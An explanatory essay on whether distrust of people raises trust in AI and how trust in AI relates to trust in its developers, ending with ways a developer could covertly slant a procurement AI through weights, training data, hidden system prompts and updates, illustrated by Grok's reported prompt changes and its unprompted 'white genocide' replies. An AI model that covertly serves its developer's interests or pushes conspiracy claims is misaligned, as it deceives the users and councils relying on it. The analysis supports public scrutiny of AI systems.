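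The same participants trusted AI less than their family and close friends but more than strangers. Americans trusted AI software about as much as they trusted ordinary friends and relatives they didn't know well, while Chinese participants trusted it more. These comparisons may matter more to the councillor than the correlations do. Suppose one resident rates the other camp's trustworthiness 2 out of 10 and the machine's 4, while a more trusting resident rates them 5 and 7. The second resident trusts the machine more, as the spillover hypothesis predicts, but both would choose it over the other camp. People who distrust one another could therefore prefer a machine even if their distrust doesn't make them trust it more.

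These ratings show less clearly whether participants would give the machine authority. Zhang and colleagues' examples of AI included robot vacuum cleaners and smart speakers, and people can trust such devices more than strangers without wanting them to set taxes. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how often others had deceived them and how much it had affected them. Among Chinese participants, those with more experience of deception trusted AI software slightly less, and among Americans there was no clear relationship. Neither result supports the idea that people who have suffered from human dishonesty trust AI more.

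*Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* found no link between the two kinds of trust, but its sample consisted of 90 men, according to Dolan (2023), in *Neuroimaging study finds trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence*. Christian Montag, who co-wrote the study, later returned to the question with larger samples of 954 people in Germany and 535 in Singapore (Montag, Becker and Li 2024, *On trust in humans and trust in artificial intelligence*). In both countries, people who trusted humans more also tended to trust AI more, though the association was weak in Germany and moderate in Singapore.

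The best evidence for substitution among individuals is a Swiss survey of 923 people from March 2025. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) measured general trust with statements such as "If given a chance, most people would try to take advantage of you", and trust in AI with statements such as "AI makes fair decisions". As Michel and Siegrist had predicted, people who distrusted others had slightly more trust in AI, and people with more trust in AI wanted it to do a larger share of various tasks.

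However, the same distrustful people were also more likely to agree that AI can intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice. Michel and Siegrist suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the programmers. Someone who expects people to take advantage of her may expect them to build machines that do the same. Distrustful people thus tended to think better of the machine's fairness but worse of what somebody might make it do. These views resemble the councillor's premise that a machine has no side and her opponent's premise that someone builds it. Only the opinion about fairness was related to how much people wanted to use AI. Respondents who believed that AI could deliberately mislead them wanted it to do about as much as others did.

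The Swiss result may conflict less with the American and Asian ones than it seems. Michel and Siegrist estimated the effect of general trust while controlling for trust in AI providers and regulators and for confidence in the future of society. People who trust strangers tend to trust institutions too, and a simple comparison like Jones's doesn't separate the two effects. If trust in institutions makes people more favourable to AI and trust in strangers makes them slightly less so, general trust could be linked to favourable views of AI in a simple comparison but to unfavourable ones after adjustment. This is only a possible explanation, because the surveys also differed in country and in what they asked about AI.

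### The "deferred trust" study

A Colombian study supports substitution more directly, but the evidence is weak. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 psychology and nursing students whether they would choose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide in each of 30 situations. The situations ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. Students chose adults most often (35% of choices) and AI next (28%). They preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones.

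Students who had said beforehand that they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust", in which people who distrust other people rely on machines instead. But each student had to choose one of five guides, so a student who ruled out priests and adults would choose AI more often even if she thought no more highly of it than other students did.

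Collective decisions arguably work like this too, because somebody has to set the budget and residents can only choose among the candidates. In that respect, choosing between guides is more realistic than rating AI on its own. But the students were only choosing an adviser, and they could ignore the advice. The sample is also too small to provide strong evidence. The researchers fitted machine-learning models to predict each type of choice in each situation, and with 55 students, most of them women of about 19, such models can easily find patterns that would not recur in another group.

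### Suspicion of a particular decider

The councillor is relying on residents to see the machine as impartial, and people do seem to see AI that way. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports three online studies about decisions that allocate something scarce. In an exploratory study, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies that assessed applicants differently, one of them using an experienced human resources manager. Across the research, people valued impartiality in such decisions and considered AI more capable of it than humans, but they still preferred a human to decide.

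People evidently want more than impartiality from whoever makes decisions about them. Claudy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people considered algorithmic hiring and lay-off decisions less fair because they thought an algorithm could not put information in context. An applicant who took two years off to care for a parent may prefer a manager who might be biased but will listen to the explanation, rather than a machine that treats every gap in employment alike.

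In two further studies, with 369 and 318 people, Claudy and colleagues prompted participants to think that a human decider might be biased, and the preference switched to AI. So people who are not generally distrustful may still choose a machine if they suspect the person who would otherwise decide. Most of the surveys measure general distrust of strangers, which is only loosely related to that suspicion.

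In the town's debate, however, residents would hear from the councillor that their neighbours are biased, and from her opponent that the company that built the system has its own interests. An experiment that reminded participants of both would be a better guide to how residents would vote than one that mentioned only human bias.

A machine seems especially unlikely to be corrupt, since it has no use for a bribe. *Perceived Corruption Reduces Algorithm Aversion*, a paper by the marketing researcher Noah Castelo, links corruption to algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs well. Zhang and colleagues summarise cross-national research as suggesting that people in less corrupt countries prefer human deciders, while people in more corrupt ones are more inclined towards algorithms. Albania's government used the same reasoning when it gave an AI "minister"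 responsibility for public procurement.

Comparing corrupt and less corrupt countries has the same weaknesses as the 38-country study, because corruption also correlates with low income and weak democracy. But perceived corruption is more relevant to the argument than interpersonal trust, because it concerns the officials the machine would replace rather than strangers in general. It also gives citizens a reason to ask who will choose the machine, since an official who can no longer sell contracts might still sell the job of setting up the system that awards them.

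Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan tested something closer to a collective decision in *Ruled by Robots*, an online experiment in which participants chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, but worry about biased humans did not explain the choice. This counts against the simplest version of substitution, in which people choose a machine because they expect a person to be unfair. The participants may have seen dividing money as a calculation, whereas Claudy and colleagues' participants imagined someone judging their suitability for a job.

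Participants viewed human decisions more favourably, even though they had chosen the algorithm. Their ratings depended mainly on what they gained and whether the decision fitted their idea of fairness, and they reacted very badly to divisions that followed no recognisable principle. Residents who vote to let a machine divide the budget may therefore still resent the result. If the hill's residents get less than they hoped for, they will want to know which principle produced that result, and telling them that the system is neutral will not answer their question.

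### Betrayal

People may also prefer a machine because they would mind its failures less than a person's betrayal. Economists use the term betrayal aversion for a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, beyond the dislike of losing money. A person with this aversion may accept a 5% risk of losing her savings to a market crash but refuse a 5% risk of losing them to a dishonest adviser.

*Till Tech Do Us Part*, an article in Management Science, describes an experimental financial market in which participants could rely on a human or an algorithmic adviser. The risk of betrayal was the same with both. Betrayal aversion made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the human, but it had no such effect with the algorithm. Reluctance to take the human's advice reduced participants' later earnings by 20%, while those with the algorithmic adviser had no such loss.

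This difference fits Baier's distinction between trusting a person and relying on a routine such as Kant's. If residents think of the machine as they think of a clock, they can accept the risk of a bad budget without also accepting the risk that someone has made fools of them. This could be a considerable relief to two camps that feel cheated by each other, even if the machine's budgets were no better than the council's.

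The absence of this aversion helped participants in the experiment because the algorithm was no riskier than the human. In the town, it could leave residents less careful than they should be. If a developer deliberately built the system to favour one camp, that would be betrayal by a person, but residents might react as if the system had malfunctioned. Participants also risked their own money and could decide whether to follow an adviser. Residents who opposed the machine and lost the vote would have no such choice, and they might blame their neighbours for its mistakes.

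### Distrust of institutions

Evidence for spillover is stronger when researchers ask about trust in institutions instead of trust in strangers. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed telephone interviews that Pew conducted with 32,330 adults in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020. Of those who gave an opinion, 65% said the development of AI had mostly been good for society. Rice and Wu related this answer to people's average trust in the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders, on a scale from 1 to 4.

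Rice and Wu adjusted for factors such as age, education, religiousness and attitudes to science, and found that each extra point of institutional trust multiplied the odds of thinking AI good for society by 1.66. One extra point would raise a 65% chance to about 76%. The relationship was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 economies when they analysed each separately. Trust in business leaders had the strongest influence, and trust in the military was unrelated to opinions of AI.

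The exceptions were Taiwan, India and South Korea, where the estimates were also positive but small enough to be due to chance. All three are among the economies most favourable to AI, with 80% of people in Taiwan considering it good for society. High approval alone does not explain the small estimates, because the relationship with institutional trust was strongest in Japan, where 78% approved. None of the 20 economies showed the negative relationship expected if people who distrust institutions saw AI as the alternative.

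These interviews took place before modern chatbots, when many respondents had probably not knowingly used AI. People with little experience of a technology may judge it by who promotes it, so the relationship could be weaker now. The interviewers also asked only whether AI is good for society.

Newer research has had similar results. Michel and Siegrist (2025) found that people who trusted AI providers and regulators also trusted AI more and distrusted it less. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, notes that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in the AI system it uses, as when patients accept an automated diagnosis because they trust the health service. Trust in sources of information may work similarly. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that trust in online information was the strongest predictor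 of willingness to give AI a role such as teacher or doctor.

Rice and Wu cite a survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries that found a strong association between trust in institutions and confidence in those same institutions to use and govern AI. Part of this association almost follows from the wording of the questions, since a resident who distrusts the tax office will hardly be confident that it will use AI well. But the town would face this kind of spillover, because the council would buy the machine and the finance office would run it.

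Distrust of other people and distrust of institutions may therefore have opposite effects on the town's decision. Residents who distrust the other camp but trust the council to supervise a supplier would be the most likely to accept the machine. Those who also distrust the council have more reason to want a different decider, but less reason to accept one the council has chosen. The surveys did not compare these two groups, which would require questions about both kinds of trust and about a specific decision.

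### The kind of decision

Distrust also matters more for some decisions than for others. The Colombian students mostly chose AI for factual questions, and Michel and Siegrist found a similar pattern across 17 tasks. Their respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much of each task they would give to AI, how objective the task was, and how risky an error would be. The table gives the averages for four of the tasks.

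| Task | Preferred share for AI | Objectivity | Risk of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a weather forecast | 62 | 63 | 41 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 |
| Grading a high-school maths exam | 49 | 69 | 42 |
| Grading a high-school essay | 33 | 51 | 44 |

Respondents considered the two grading tasks about equally risky but grading the essay less objective, and they wanted less AI for the essay. They considered a court judgment as objective as a weather forecast but much riskier, and they gave AI a smaller share of it than of any other task. Nearly a quarter wanted no AI in it at all. People who suspect a judge of bias may still be unwilling to risk a machine's mistakes when someone could go to prison.

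This is a problem for the councillor, because the disputes that people most want a neutral party to settle often have no objective answer. The two camps could probably agree on a machine that measures how badly the hill's road has deteriorated, since each suspects the other of exaggerating and both can imagine a correct measurement. But whether the road matters more than the school roof is a question of priorities. A resident who rejects the machine's answer to that question may disagree with it without thinking the machine biased, and she cannot ask it to reconsider as she could ask a councillor who needs her vote.

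The Corps of Engineers dealt with a similar problem by giving everything a money value, which turned a quarrel over priorities into a calculation. The town could do the same by voting on how much weight to give to safety, children and the number of people affected, and then having the system apply those weights. Distrust between the camps would make the system more acceptable, since neither would want the other to apply the weights. But the camps would first have to agree on the weights, and each would have reason to work out beforehand which ones would get its own project funded.

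## Whether trust in an AI system depends on trust in its developer

Residents who would rather have an AI system than the other camp decide the budget may still object to the company that built it. The councillor's opponent argues that trusting the system means trusting its developer, because the system does what its developer made it do and residents cannot look inside it to see what that is.

Her first premise is only partly true, because a system that learns from data can behave in ways its developer did not intend or expect. If the system gives the hill too little money, the company may have wanted that result, or it may not have noticed that its data covered the hill poorly. Trusting the developer therefore means trusting both its intentions and its competence.

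Her second premise, that residents cannot inspect the system, matters less for some tasks than for others. People trust a pocket calculator without knowing who made it, because they could catch its mistakes. Residents could likewise compare a system's estimate for the road repairs with the contractor's final bill, but they have no such check on its decision about whether to repair the road or the school roof.

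Her conclusion could mean that people who trust a system depend on its developer, or that they have a favourable opinion of the developer. A patient who swallows a pill depends on the factory that made it, but she may have no opinion of the factory. Residents would likewise depend on the developer, whatever they thought of it. Whether people who trust a system also think well of its developer is a question for surveys and experiments. Philosophers have instead asked whether a machine is the kind of thing people can trust.

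### Ryan's argument and the replies

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can trust only the people and organisations behind it. Ryan was objecting to a European Commission expert group that wanted the technology itself, and not only its makers, to be trustworthy.

Ryan compares three accounts of trust. In all three, the person who trusts someone is confident that they will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they fail. The rational account requires nothing more, which makes trust a kind of prediction. The affective account, which includes Baier's, adds that the trusted party acts out of goodwill. The normative account adds a commitment for which others can hold the trusted party responsible. AI satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance rather than trust.

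One of Ryan's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Herman Tavani, is a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not run a red light when the owner's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The owner feels let down, but the robot's programming did not allow it to do anything else. In Ryan's view, the robot has disappointed the owner but not betrayed him, because only a full moral agent can betray anyone.

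Ryan also worries that calling machines trustworthy makes it easier for companies to avoid responsibility by blaming the machines. Some philosophers think nobody has enough control over a learning machine to answer for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker could then blame a crash on the car's autonomy, which he finds absurd. Similarly, residents who complained that "the system" had cheated them would draw attention away from the company.

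Ryan's argument supports the opponent's view that any trust belongs with the developer and other people behind the system, but not her claim that everyone who accepts the system trusts the developer. Residents could rely on a system without trusting anyone, for example because its developer fears a lawsuit. Baier's customers similarly kept relying on the local shop after they stopped trusting it.

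Ryan responds to two arguments that trust can extend to machines. Mark Coeckelbergh proposed that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that seem to them like social beings. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, though the two positions are compatible if Coeckelbergh is describing what people do and Ryan is judging whether they should. Buechner and Tavani argued that people can trust a network of humans and artificial agents, such as the auction site eBay. Ryan responds that eBay's users trust the company to deal with fraud and only rely on its algorithms.

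*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of a decision-support tool for childbirth, agrees that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but accepts that people may call a technology trustworthy as an indirect way of expressing confidence in those who made and deployed it. If survey respondents use the word this way, their answers about trust in AI partly measure trust in developers.

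The philosophers Simion and Kelp pose a more serious challenge to Ryan, because they think a system can be trustworthy partly because of its own record. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. Goodwill can make a system or person more trustworthy but isn't necessary. Suppose the town bought a system to forecast road wear, found that it was also good at ranking repairs, and kept it for that reason. Ranking repairs would arguably become one of its functions, even though its designer hadn't planned it.

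*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust based only on a record of reliable performance as naive, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. This assumption is especially risky for software, because a developer can change a system overnight, and ten fair budgets from the old version are weak evidence that the new one will be fair. Residents would still have to trust the developer to leave the system alone or to test each update properly. A record of reliability also requires some way to tell success from failure, which the town would have for repair estimates but not for the fairness of a budget.

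### People who trust chatbots but not AI companies

Trust in an AI system does not seem to depend only on trust in its developer. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues Index for 2025 reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots and about 34% trust AI companies. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% trusted chatbots but not the companies. The share would be higher if anyone trusted the companies but not the chatbots.

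The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies may partly come from the wording of the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project asked whether people trust chatbots "to act in their best interests" and whether they trust AI companies "to do what is right". A company can serve its customers well and still treat artists, workers or its neighbours badly. Someone who believes that a company trained its chatbot on stolen books could still trust the chatbot to act in their best interests but not trust the company to do what is right.

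Personal experience may also lead people to trust a chatbot more than its developer. A regular user has seen the chatbot answer hundreds of questions but knows the company mainly from the news, which covers lawsuits and lay-offs more than working products. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) describes several biases that could also raise trust in the product. People tend to assume that a system is correct because it appears knowledgeable, to attribute human intentions to it, and to assume that if it has one good quality, such as fluent writing, it has others. These biases don't necessarily raise trust in the company, which users don't see during the conversation.

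A survey that asked about trust in AI and trust in the companies developing it in the same words found almost no gap between the two. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Tampere University in Finland, analysed answers from 11,259 adults on six continents who used AI or other smart technology. In autumn 2024, they rated how much they trusted "AI in general", technology companies developing AI, and social media giants on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table gives the averages for six of the countries.

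| Country | AI in general | Companies developing AI | Social media giants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.03 |
| Japan | 3.81 | 3.93 | 3.45 |
| Australia | 3.45 | 3.64 | 3.10 |
| United States | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.02 |
| Finland | 3.37 | 3.21 | 2.86 |
| Germany | 3.14 | 3.06 | 2.46 |

Average trust in AI and in the companies developing it differed by less than 0.2 points in all 12 countries, and in five of them people trusted the companies slightly more. Different wording could therefore explain much of the gap in the Global Dialogues. But "AI in general" also differs from a chatbot that someone uses every day, since it includes face recognition by the police and software that rejects job applications. The Tampere result also fits the explanation from personal experience. A better test would be to ask the same people, in the same words, how much they trust the chatbot they use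 and the company that makes it.

The study mainly aimed to find out what predicts each kind of trust. The most consistent predictor was what psychologists call relatedness, which the researchers measured by asking, for example, whether new technologies had helped respondents feel close to people who matter to them. Depending on the country, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in relatedness went with an increase of 0.19 to 0.40 standard deviations in trust in AI and 0.17 to 0.40 in trust in the companies developing it. Positive attitudes to AI predicted trust in AI in every country and trust in the companies in every country except Ireland. Confidence in being able to learn to use AI predicted trust in AI in nine countries but trust in the companies in only three.

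Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that feeling connected to other users creates a sense of safety from which trust can grow. Cheerful respondents may instead have rated everything highly. The same factors explained more of the variation in trust in AI (28% to 50%) than in trust in the companies (11% to 37%). Opinions of the companies evidently depend more on factors the researchers did not include, possibly scandals such as the 2018 Facebook data breach, which they mention.

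Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers*, a summary for the public, claims that the study highlights a close relationship between trust in AI and trust in the companies that develop it. The two had similar averages and predictors, which suggests a relationship, but the researchers analysed them separately and did not report whether the people who trusted the companies were the ones who trusted AI. They do cite earlier studies in which people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes to AI.

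An older American survey found no such link. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), trust in governments, companies, universities and other bodies to develop or manage AI did not predict support for developing it. Earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the responsible institutions supported the technology more. Few people in 2019 could have named a company that developed AI, so they may not have connected their opinions of AI with their opinions of its developers. Like Jones's survey, this one asked about support for developing AI, not trust in a particular system.

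### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Chinese users of the chatbots DeepSeek and ChatGPT probably know that a Chinese company makes the first and an American company, OpenAI, makes the second. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. The paper distinguishes cognitive trust, a belief that the system is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which includes a willingness to share one's feelings and ideas with it.

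On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepSeek scored 3.58 for cognitive trust and ChatGPT 3.50. For affective trust, DeepSeek scored 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18. Measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), DeepSeek's advantage was 0.13 for cognitive trust and 0.38 for affective trust. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The advantage depended on institutional trust, which the researchers measured with statements about the Chinese government's ability to develop and regulate AI. The table compares people whose institutional trust was one standard deviation below and above average.

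| Kind of trust | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with little trust in the Chinese government trusted DeepSeek barely more than ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government extend that trust to the Chinese product. But these people also trusted ChatGPT more than others did, by 0.24 points for cognitive trust and 0.14 for affective trust, even though the government restricts access to it. A general readiness to trust would explain their higher trust in ChatGPT, and an effect of the product's origin would explain why the increase was larger for DeepSeek.

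DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in more than origin. DeepSeek may handle Chinese idioms better, and people in China often need special software to reach ChatGPT. The respondents were mostly young students who had used such software. To isolate the effect of origin, researchers would have to vary a system's apparent developer while keeping the system itself the same.

### The same model under a different name

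*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) came close to making this comparison. A German university had given its students and staff a chatbot with the university's name and colours. By default it ran on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. The university had not trained or fine-tuned the model, and the only standing instruction it gave the model was "You're a helpful assistant."

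Of the 526 people who took part, 116 regularly used both chatbots and rated each from 1 to 5.

| Rating | University's chatbot | ChatGPT | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Invented facts noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |

The concern for privacy was partly justified, since the university kept its users' chats out of model training. The ratings for invented facts are harder to defend. When the researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, the university's gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the university's version was more accurate. Users may have noticed fewer errors because the university's logo reassured them, or because its chat window, unlike ChatGPT's, didn't warn about mistakes.

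The gap in trust was nearly six times as large as DeepSeek's advantage in cognitive trust, but it may overstate the effect of the name. Participants had chosen which chatbots to use, and the researchers recruited some of them through the university chatbot's start page. People who used only the university's chatbot did not trust it significantly more than people who used only ChatGPT trusted ChatGPT. Both groups may have picked a chatbot they already trusted, or the gap may appear only when people compare the two directly.

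Hannig and colleagues also predicted that the gap between trust in the university's chatbot and trust in ChatGPT would be wider among people who trusted the university more, but they didn't find this. Each extra point of trust in the university was associated with about 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT and 0.34 points more in the university's chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. The university had no part in ChatGPT, so the researchers think trusting people may simply trust most things.

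*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the AI was named either DiscoveryAI or the Chinese-sounding ZhengheAI. The perceived origin did not change how well the AI persuaded people. But people can judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it, and reject it. Residents would have less opportunity to do that with a budget that took effect at once, so the AI's origin could matter more to them.

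The same experiment measured trust with statements about benevolence, integrity and competence. Ratings of benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.97, so the researchers combined them. Participants hardly distinguished between an AI that means well and one that is honest and consistent, a difference that matters a great deal on Baier's account.

Neither comparison randomly varied whether the same public decision-making system was described as the work of a government, a company, a university or a foreign state, but surveys do suggest which of these people would prefer. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares how much the American public and AI researchers trusted different institutions to shape AI in the public interest. The public gave university researchers an average score of 1.56 and the US government 1.05. The public rated non-governmental scientific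 organisations 0.30 points above the US government (1.35 and 1.05), while the AI researchers rated them 1.18 points above it (2.12 and 0.94). People who know the field seem to care much more about who is in charge, so changing the town's supplier might reassure experts more than residents.

Trust in one AI brand can also change independently of trust in another. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that net trust in Google's Gemini rose by six points among Americans in a year, while net trust in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell by 5.5. A single attitude to AI in general could not produce these opposite trends. The poll can't show whether people were reacting to the products or to the companies, because a brand name covers both.

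### Distrust of the developer and distrust of the deployer

The German university deployed the chatbot, OpenAI developed the model, and Microsoft ran it in a Swedish data centre. The university could decide who had access, what the screen looked like and whether chats were used for training, but not what GPT-4o had learned. Users who trusted the chatbot because of the university's logo had good reason to expect privacy, but not accurate answers.

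A government that buys an AI system is in a similar position. In the town, the developer would train and update the system, and the finance office would supply the figures, write the instructions and decide when to use it. If residents suspect the company favours the centre of town, the council could look for another supplier. If they suspect the finance office understates the hill's repair costs, a new supplier would not help, because the new system would receive the same figures. Paaßen and colleagues' insurance customer had the second kind of suspicion.

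Survey questions often mix trust in an AI system with trust in its developer. When a respondent says she distrusts "AI in government", she may be thinking of ministers, the company that sold them the system, or the technology. The Chinese survey measured trust in another party, the government as regulator of the companies. A resident may accept a product from a company she distrusts because she expects a regulator to punish the company for cheating.

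People have only a mild preference about who should regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with features varied at random. Putting government in charge instead of letting technology companies regulate themselves raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about three percentage points, whereas putting safety ahead of innovation raised it by 12. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government regulation, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred company self-regulation.

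Residents might therefore accept a system from a developer they would not otherwise trust if they respect the organisation deploying it. This would help the councillor, but it would make the finance office's reputation a poor guide to the system's quality, because the office would be vouching for software it had not built and might be unable to inspect.

### The fifth premise

The opponent's fifth premise, that people must either trust the developer or be able to check its work, is too strong as a prediction about behaviour. At least a fifth of people in the Global Dialogues appear to trust chatbots without trusting the companies, and hardly any of them can check how a chatbot works. But they were thinking of a tool they can stop using, whereas residents could not opt out of the town's budget.

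The closest evidence about public decisions is Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, in which trust in government fell sharply when the AI system was hard to understand. In the tax version of the vignette, the system's manufacturer was secretive, which gave participants a reason to distrust the developer and no way to check its work. Many people may accept a system without thinking about its developer until someone gives them a reason to, and in a divided town the side that gets less money will have a strong incentive to look for such a reason.

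The survey results show only what people do, so they do not refute the premise as a standard for when people have good reason to accept a machine's decisions. Some users who distrust an AI company may still partly meet that standard, because they can reason that the company would lose them as customers if its chatbot misled them. Residents could not reason this way about the budget system, because the company's customer would be the council. The company could favour one camp and keep the contract as long as the council did not notice or did not mind.

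## How a developer could turn a system to its own benefit

Even an attentive council could miss favouritism, because a rigged decision can look exactly like a fair one. Suppose the town lets an AI system award the contract to repair the hill's road, much as Albania has put an AI minister in charge of public procurement. The system scores each bid out of 100 on price and on quality, with cheaper bids scoring higher on price, and then combines the two scores.

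| | Price | Quality | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 90 | 70 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| Bid B | 75 | 88 | 80.2 | 81.5 |

Suppose an AI system scores two bids for a council's road contract on price and quality. Bid A wins if price counts for 60% of the total, and bid B wins if price and quality count equally. Either weighting is defensible, because a council that is short of money has reason to stress price, and one that has repaired the same road twice in five years has reason to stress quality. If the developer owned shares in the firm behind bid B, it could set equal weights and give durability as the reason, and nobody could tell from the award alone that this was a pretext.

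The winner changes when price counts for about 54.5%, so a developer that had already seen the bids would only need to set the weight slightly below that. The council could prevent this by fixing the weights before anyone bids, but the developer could still alter the scores. With price at 60%, raising bid B's quality score from 88 to 93 would bring its total to 82.2 points and win it the contract. Quality is a matter of judgement, unlike price, which anyone can check, and few residents could explain why a road builder deserves 88 rather than 93.

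### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can influence the award long before the first bid arrives. Many AI systems now use a large language model, which learns to generate text by training on huge amounts of existing text. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) lists design choices that can give such a model particular views, on purpose or by accident, including the selection of training data, the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and the instructions and filters that the developer adds.

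For the road contract, the training data might include past tenders. If officials scored large firms highly, a system that learned from their decisions would probably do the same. A developer that wanted to help a large firm could also leave out the tenders that small firms had won. The developer then trains the system further by rewarding some answers over others, often based on people's ratings. If the developer picks raters who like glossy proposals, the system will favour firms that can afford them. An inspector who searched the finished system would not find a rule naming bid B.

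Standing instructions are much easier to change. Developers put these in a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation that users usually don't see. Adding one sentence, such as "give particular weight to durability", could change the winner within minutes, without retraining. A developer can also write different prompts for different uses. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that the website for Grok, xAI's chatbot, exposed the prompts for several personas, including a therapist and one instructed to convince users that conspiracy theories are true.

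A developer can use updates to change any of these choices after the council has tested the system and signed the contract. The developer also decides who gets which version. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI has a separate version of Grok for businesses called "Unprompted Grok". Access can be very valuable even if the developer never changes the scoring. If the firm behind bid B could use the system before its competitors, it could keep testing drafts until it found the highest-scoring one, and it would then win under the same rules as everyone else.

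### Other reasons for a slanted result

A resident who discovers that the system keeps choosing the same firm cannot tell from this alone whether anyone cheated. It is deliberate manipulation if the developer, or someone working for it, wanted the firm to win and concealed this. But the same pattern can also arise by accident if the developer used the old tenders without noticing that officials had favoured large firms. Small firms lose just as much in both cases, but a developer that made an honest mistake will probably want to correct it.

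A developer can also build in values openly. Teuken's developers explicitly designed the German language model to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. If the developer of the road system announced that local firms would get five extra points, residents could argue about the rule, vote against it or buy a different system. They can't do any of this if they don't know about the preference.

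Sometimes a system does things that its developer would have forbidden. If the developer rewards the system for choosing contractors whose work attracts few complaints, the system might learn to favour firms that make it hard to complain. The developer gains nothing from this and, like the council, may not have expected it.

The council needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. Changing suppliers would end deliberate favouritism by the old one, but a new supplier could reproduce an unintended bias by training its system on the same tenders. The explanations are hard to tell apart, even when a developer publishes its own account of what went wrong, as xAI did several times in 2025.

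### The changes to Grok

Users of X had begun asking Grok to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. This is similar to how the councillor wants to use her system, except that the users could ignore Grok's rulings. In February 2025, some of them discovered that a change to Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In a post preserved by Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote that this person had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

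xAI withdrew the instruction, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers to the same questions remained milder. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that the company also used less visible controls, such as further training. Grok also searches X for material, so its answers may have changed because the posts it found had changed. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

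The next change was much easier to notice. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly amplified. It did this even when people asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's statistics. Several replies included the claim that Grok had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. Users complained, and Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern. The replies later disappeared from X.

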